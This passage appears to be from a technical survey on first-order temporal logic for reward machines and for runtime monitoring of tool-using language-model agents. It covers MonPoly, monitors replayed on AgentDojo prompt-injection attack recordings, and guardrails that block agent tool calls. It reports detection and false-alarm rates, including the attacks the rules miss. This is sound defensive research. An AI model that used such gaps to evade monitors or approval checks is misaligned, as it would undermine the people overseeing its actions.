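The DFA for six checkpoints still needs 65 states to track the visits, even though the formula is shorter. The combined method creates two artificial copies of each episode for every DFA state, so each episode would produce 130 copies.

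### Machines that read the state directly

In *Do It for HER*, the user supplies the formula, including its numerical thresholds, whereas in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) the learner finds the thresholds. Symbolic reward machines have arithmetic conditions on their edges, such as x ≥ 5 ∧ x < 6, and read the environment's state without a labelling function. Krug and Neider object that first-order reward machines need someone to define the relevant intervals in advance, and that Ardon and colleagues tested them only in small, discrete environments.

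The learning algorithm starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine's predicted rewards differ from the real ones, the algorithm adds the episode to a list of counterexamples and uses a solver to find the smallest machine consistent with the whole list. In one version, the user provides the possible conditions. In the other, the user provides only a template, such as "the position is inside some box", and the solver finds the boundaries.

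Krug and Neider tested this in an office building where a robot has to visit two offices and return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. They also used a second office task and a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Both versions learned optimal policies when positions were discrete, and good but not optimal policies when positions were continuous.

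The learned machines were also close to the real ones. In the continuous office building, one condition that should have covered positions from x = 5 to x = 6 covered about 4.99995 to 6.00046. The robot can occasionally stop in the thin strip between a real boundary and the learned one and receive a different reward from the one the machine predicts.

These conditions describe positions and speeds and don't quantify over objects. "Visit every office in any order" would need a separate condition for each office and a state for each set of offices already visited, as in an ordinary reward machine.

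## Monitoring quantified rules on agents' traces

A monitor reports whether an agent has broken a specification, whereas a learner uses the specification to shape what the agent does. At any point in a run only finitely many objects have appeared, so a monitor can often handle rules about pairs of objects that no monodic formula can express. Monitoring is difficult because the rest of the run is unknown and, for software agents, because the logs are incomplete.

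### Recorded traces and unfinished ones

In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) distinguish two problems, both called monitoring. The *word problem* is to evaluate a formula on a recorded finite trace. The *prefix problem* is to decide whether an unfinished trace already has a definite verdict. The trace is a *good prefix* if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula and a *bad prefix* if none does.

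In one version of FO-LTL, a quantifier ranges only over objects that occur in the current event. For example, the rule □∀x(Sms(x) → Contact(x)) allows a phone app to text only people in the user's address book. A program can check this rule by looking up each number that the log shows the app texting, without considering the unlimited numbers that never occur.

| Problem | Propositional LTL | First-order version |
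|---|---|---|
| satisfiability | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| word problem | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| prefix problem | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The word problem becomes PSPACE-complete because quantifiers can nest. With k nested quantifiers, even a log with one moment and two objects has 2ᵏ combinations to consider. Real rules seldom nest more than two or three quantifiers, so checking a log is usually practical.

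The prefix problem is much harder. For any formula φ, the formula ○φ places no constraint on the first moment of a trace, so a trace with a single moment is a bad prefix for ○φ exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. A monitor that recognised every bad prefix would therefore decide satisfiability, which is impossible here.

In principle, the decidable fragments avoid this problem. The monodic guarded fragment with equality can describe a finite prefix exactly, using formulas such as ∀x(Req(x) → x = a ∨ x = b) for a moment when only a and b come in. The prefix is bad exactly when its description and the rule are jointly unsatisfiable, which is decidable in this fragment. But a monitor would have to solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem after every event.

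Some monitors avoid the prefix problem by treating the trace so far as complete and solving the word problem again after each event. Their verdicts can change back and forth. For the assistant's rule, □∀x(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), the verdict would be false whenever a request is pending and true whenever the backlog is empty. Bauer and colleagues require a definite verdict to be final. Their monitor meets this requirement, and its "true" and "false" verdicts are always correct, but it is incomplete, so it may keep reporting "inconclusive" after a bad prefix.

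### Why the assistant's rule needs a deadline

Like its propositional version, the assistant's quantified rule never gets a definite verdict. Even requests pending for a year might all be completed tomorrow, and at any point the next request might never be completed.

A rule is *monitorable* if every finite trace has some continuation that brings a definite verdict. The assistant's rule is not monitorable, and no improvement in the monitor can change that. One can instead change the rule by adding a deadline. If time is in days and ◇[0,3] means "now or within three days", the new rule is

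□∀x(Req(x) → ◇[0,3] Done(x)).

If request a arrives on day 1 and the log reaches day 5 without Done(a), the trace is a bad prefix. The new rule is stricter than the old one because completing a request on the fourth day counts as a violation, and no deadline would make the two rules equivalent.

The monitor also needs evidence that the deadline has passed. If the assistant crashes and the log stops on day 2, nothing in the trace shows that day 5 has come. Regular clock entries in the log solve this problem.

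### Metric first-order temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time limits and past operators to FO-LTL. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, give every moment i a whole-number time stamp τᵢ and a finite set of events. Time stamps never decrease, and they eventually pass every number, but several moments can share one. The main past operator is S (since), where I is an interval:

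- φ S_I ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ in I, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i.
- ◆_I ψ (once) abbreviates true S_I ψ, so it means that ψ is true now or was true earlier, within the limits of I.

The future operators have intervals too. Without an interval, an operator has no time limit.

MonPoly is a monitor for this logic, and its developers include Basin and several of his co-authors. It accepts policies of the form □∀x φ in which every future operator inside φ has a finite limit, so that any violation shows up after finitely many events. At each moment, the tool evaluates ¬φ and reports the objects that make it true. For the deadline rule, it evaluates

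Req(x) ∧ ¬◇[0,3] Done(x)

and so names the request that the assistant missed. It has to wait until the three days are over before it can evaluate the second part.

This method is compatible with the undecidability of the prefix problem because MonPoly does not look for contradictions in a policy. If a policy is contradictory, every trace is a bad prefix from the start, but MonPoly reports a violation only once the policy fails at a moment the log has reached. Basin and colleagues note that it may therefore report a bad prefix late, though it always reports one eventually.

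The policies need not be monodic. With a limit of 24 hours, the courier rule becomes

□∀x∀y(Collects(x, y) → ◇[0,24] Delivers(x, y)),

and a monitor can store the pairs of couriers and items for which delivery is still due. Arrival order needs no deadline, because serving someone out of turn is visible at once. If ⊖ means "at the previous moment" and no request comes in twice, a violation is a pair x, y that satisfies

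Done(y) ∧ ◆(Req(y) ∧ ⊖◆Req(x)) ∧ ¬◆Done(x).

The assistant has then completed y while x, which came in earlier, is still waiting. This version lets the assistant complete x and y at the same moment.

### Formulas with finitely many answers

MonPoly stores the objects that satisfy each part of a formula in a table, as a database does, so every table has to be finite. The formula ¬Done(x) by itself would need an infinite table, because it is true of every object in an infinite domain except the few that the assistant is completing. The table for Req(x) ∧ ¬Done(x) is finite, because Req(x) supplies a finite list and ¬Done(x) only removes entries from it.

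This is the idea behind the *safe-range* condition, which comes from database theory. MonPoly enforces it with restrictions on the form of the formula:

- In α ∧ ¬β, every free variable of β must also be free in α.
- In α ∨ β, both parts must have the same free variables.
- In α S β and α U β, every free variable of α must also be free in β, and U needs a finite limit.

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, give an example of a reasonable policy that fails the test. A manager must approve every published report within six days, and a natural first attempt is Publish(r) → ◇[0,6] Approve(m, r). Its negation,

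Publish(r) ∧ ¬◇[0,6] Approve(m, r),

is true of a published report r together with every m that did not approve it, which includes infinitely many objects that are not even managers. The variable m occurs only in the negated part. Replacing Approve(m, r) with ∃m Approve(m, r) solves the problem and also expresses the policy correctly, since a missing approval is not the fault of any particular manager.

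The condition is like a guard but looser, because separate atoms can supply the variables, as Done(y) and Req(x) do in the formula for arrival order.

Rewriting a policy into an acceptable form can be difficult. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) calls the corresponding fragment of VeriMon, a formally verified relative of MonPoly, "rather restrictive". A monitor can instead represent infinite tables by automata. This removes the restrictions on negation and quantifiers, but Basin and colleagues report that it is significantly slower.

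### What the monitor has to store

Suppose that an assistant may delete a file only if the user approved its deletion within the last three hours:

□∀x(Delete(x) → ◆[0,3] Approve(x)).

The monitor keeps a table of approved files, each with the time of its latest approval. At every event, it discards entries more than three hours old, adds the new approvals, and then reports any deleted file that isn't in the table as a violation.

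| Hour | Events | Table after the update | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve(a), Approve(b) | a at 1, b at 1 | none |
| 3 | Delete(a), Approve(c) | a at 1, b at 1, c at 3 | none |
| 5 | Delete(b), Delete(c) | c at 3 | b |

This table's size depends on how many files the user approves in three hours, not on the length of the log. Without the time limit, approvals would never expire, and the table would grow with every newly approved file. A monitor for the deadline rule also has to store each request until the assistant completes it or its three days pass.

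*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for a restricted class of formulas, a monitor needs memory at most polynomial in the amount of data that has appeared so far. This is far less than it would need to store an automaton state for every set of requests, but it can still be a lot for an assistant that runs for years.

No monitor can avoid such growth for every rule. Bauer and colleagues compared their automaton-based monitor with one based on progression, using random traces of 100 events. For one formula, the progression monitor accumulated redundant copies of the same requirement, while the automata stayed about the same size. For another, which linked a later event to the particular objects of an earlier one, both monitors tended to grow because they had to store each object until its later event occurred.

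Monitoring long logs is practical if one can divide them. In a case study with Google, MonPoly's developers checked policies on a log of over 26 billion events from two years. They cut the log into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice separately.

### Five generic rules on recorded agent runs

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses which tools to call, such as functions that send an email or transfer money. The sequence of calls is a trace, and the arguments, such as the recipient or the amount, are its objects. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed published recordings of such agents through MFOTL monitors, without running any agents themselves.

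Their five generic rules require an earlier approval for five kinds of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, and changing a setting or operating a device. The first is

□∀a(Destructive(a) → ◆Approved(a)),

and the others have the same form. A program assigns each tool to a kind by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name. Although the formula contains a variable, the replay did not match approvals with particular objects, so any earlier approval in a run would have counted for every later action.

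The main recordings come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions planted in an agent's data can divert it from the user's task. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the recordings include 1,931 successful attacks and 123 benign runs, in which there was no attack. The table shows how often at least one rule fired:

| Setting | Successful attacks | Benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 70.1% | 29.3% |
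| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| office workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules catch almost every attack but also fire on most legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could select runs for human review but should not block actions automatically. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough in principle to prevent it. But the attack may not have caused the early alarm, since the same rules fire on ordinary transfers and emails.

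#### The missing approvals

None of the AgentDojo recordings contains an approval. Each run has a single message from the user, at the start, and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. With ◆Approved(a) always false, the first rule reduces to

□∀a ¬Destructive(a),

which forbids destructive actions altogether. The other four reduce in the same way. A simple list of forbidden kinds of action would have given the same verdicts, so the figures of 70.1% and 29.3% are not evidence for or against temporal logic.

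Some agents' traces do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the user and the agent converse. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch when approvals are available.

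The monitoring software seems reliable. On STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks, each made up of several tool calls, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of cases. MonPoly, VeriMon and the independently developed DejaVu all flagged the same number of cases.

### Rules for a particular payee or recipient

Two further rules make real use of the quantifier. One allows a transfer only to a payee who already appears in the account data that the agent has read. The other allows an email only to someone who already appears in the user's contacts or similar records:

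- □∀p(Transfer(p) → ◆KnownPayee(p))
- □∀r(Send(r) → ◆KnownContact(r))

Both rules refer to the same object at an earlier and a later moment, so the same transfer can be acceptable in one run and a violation in another. The next table compares each with the generic rule for the same kind of action. Each rate is for a single rule, so the generic rates are lower than the rates for all five rules together.

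| Rule | Successful attacks | Benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| banking, generic rule for money | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| workspace, generic rule for sending | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| workspace, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule removes almost half of the false alarms and loses about a ninth of the detections. The false alarms were counted on only 25 benign banking runs, where they fell from 11 to 6, and 46 benign workspace runs, where they fell from 7 to 5.

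The effect was smaller in the larger samples recorded from all the models in AgentDojo. The payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule from 37 of 1,376 benign workspace runs. Neither rule could add alarms, because each fires only where the generic rule it replaces does. With both replacements made in the full set of five rules, the share of benign runs with an alarm fell from 29.0% to 24.2% across all four settings. The recordings still contained no approvals that the other three rules could use.

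The recordings have no time stamps, so they do not test deadlines. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly accepts an export made 12 hours after consent and reports one made 48 hours after as a violation. This confirms that the rule works as written, but not that it would catch real violations.

Every such verdict also depends on a trustworthy trace, since a monitor cannot check whether the entries are true. The study recommends that benchmarks record the time, source and approval of each action, along with nine other fields.

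### Checking a call before it runs

A monitor can also check a proposed tool call and block it before it does harm. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Agent-C. Its rule language has the keywords Before, After, Forall and Exists, and its rules can refer to a call's arguments, its output and the application's current data.

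In one example, an agent may open an order only after it has identified the customer who placed it. In FO-LTL with past operators, the rule is roughly

□∀x∀u(OpenOrder(x) ∧ Owner(x, u) → ◆∃e Identified(e, u)),

where Identified(e, u) means that a search for email address e found customer u. Agent-C's notation has no explicit quantifiers here. The variable for the order number stands for any order, and the pattern for the earlier search matches any suitable call. Identifying one customer does not give access to another customer's orders, a distinction that a rule without variables would miss.

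Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace, translates the rule into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether the longer trace still complies. If it does not, the language model has to generate another call. Agent-C can intervene partway through a call when the model's internal probabilities are available, but with commercial models it has to request a whole new call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the rules, and utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes while following them:

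| Model | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

Perfect conformance is expected of a system that blocks every violating call, and it does not show that the formal rules capture everything in the written policy. The gain in utility is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have kept the agents from finishing their tasks.

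#### Contracts without quantifiers

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) takes a propositional approach. In its system, ContrAgent, a contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, both written in LTL over finite traces. The propositions are tests from a fixed list, such as whether an argument matches a pattern, whether an amount is below a limit or how often the agent has called a tool. ContrAgent evaluates each test at the current event and passes the results to a DFA.

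The tests can inspect any argument, but no variable stores an argument for use at a later event. A contract can compare an argument with a stored value, such as the caller's identity, which is enough if the session has one caller. No fixed set of stored values is enough for an unlimited number of customers or orders, and the fixed number of variables in LTL modulo theories creates the same limitation.

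Under a contract such as □(trigger → ◇response), a refund for one customer counts as the response to every customer who has asked for one, as it does under the propositional version of the assistant's rule.

ContrAgent can use the same contract during a session and on a recording. During the session, it blocks an event only if no continuation could satisfy the contract, so a missing response never causes a block. If the response never comes, the contract stays active and fails only when the session ends. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses agree when the contract's assumption holds and every violation of its guarantee shows up in a finite prefix.

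Without variables, each check takes very little computation because the DFA only moves to its next state, whereas Agent-C queries a solver about the trace at every call. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with classifiers, other guardrails and language models acting as judges on four benchmarks. Its verdicts were reproducible, and its checks during a session were orders of magnitude faster.
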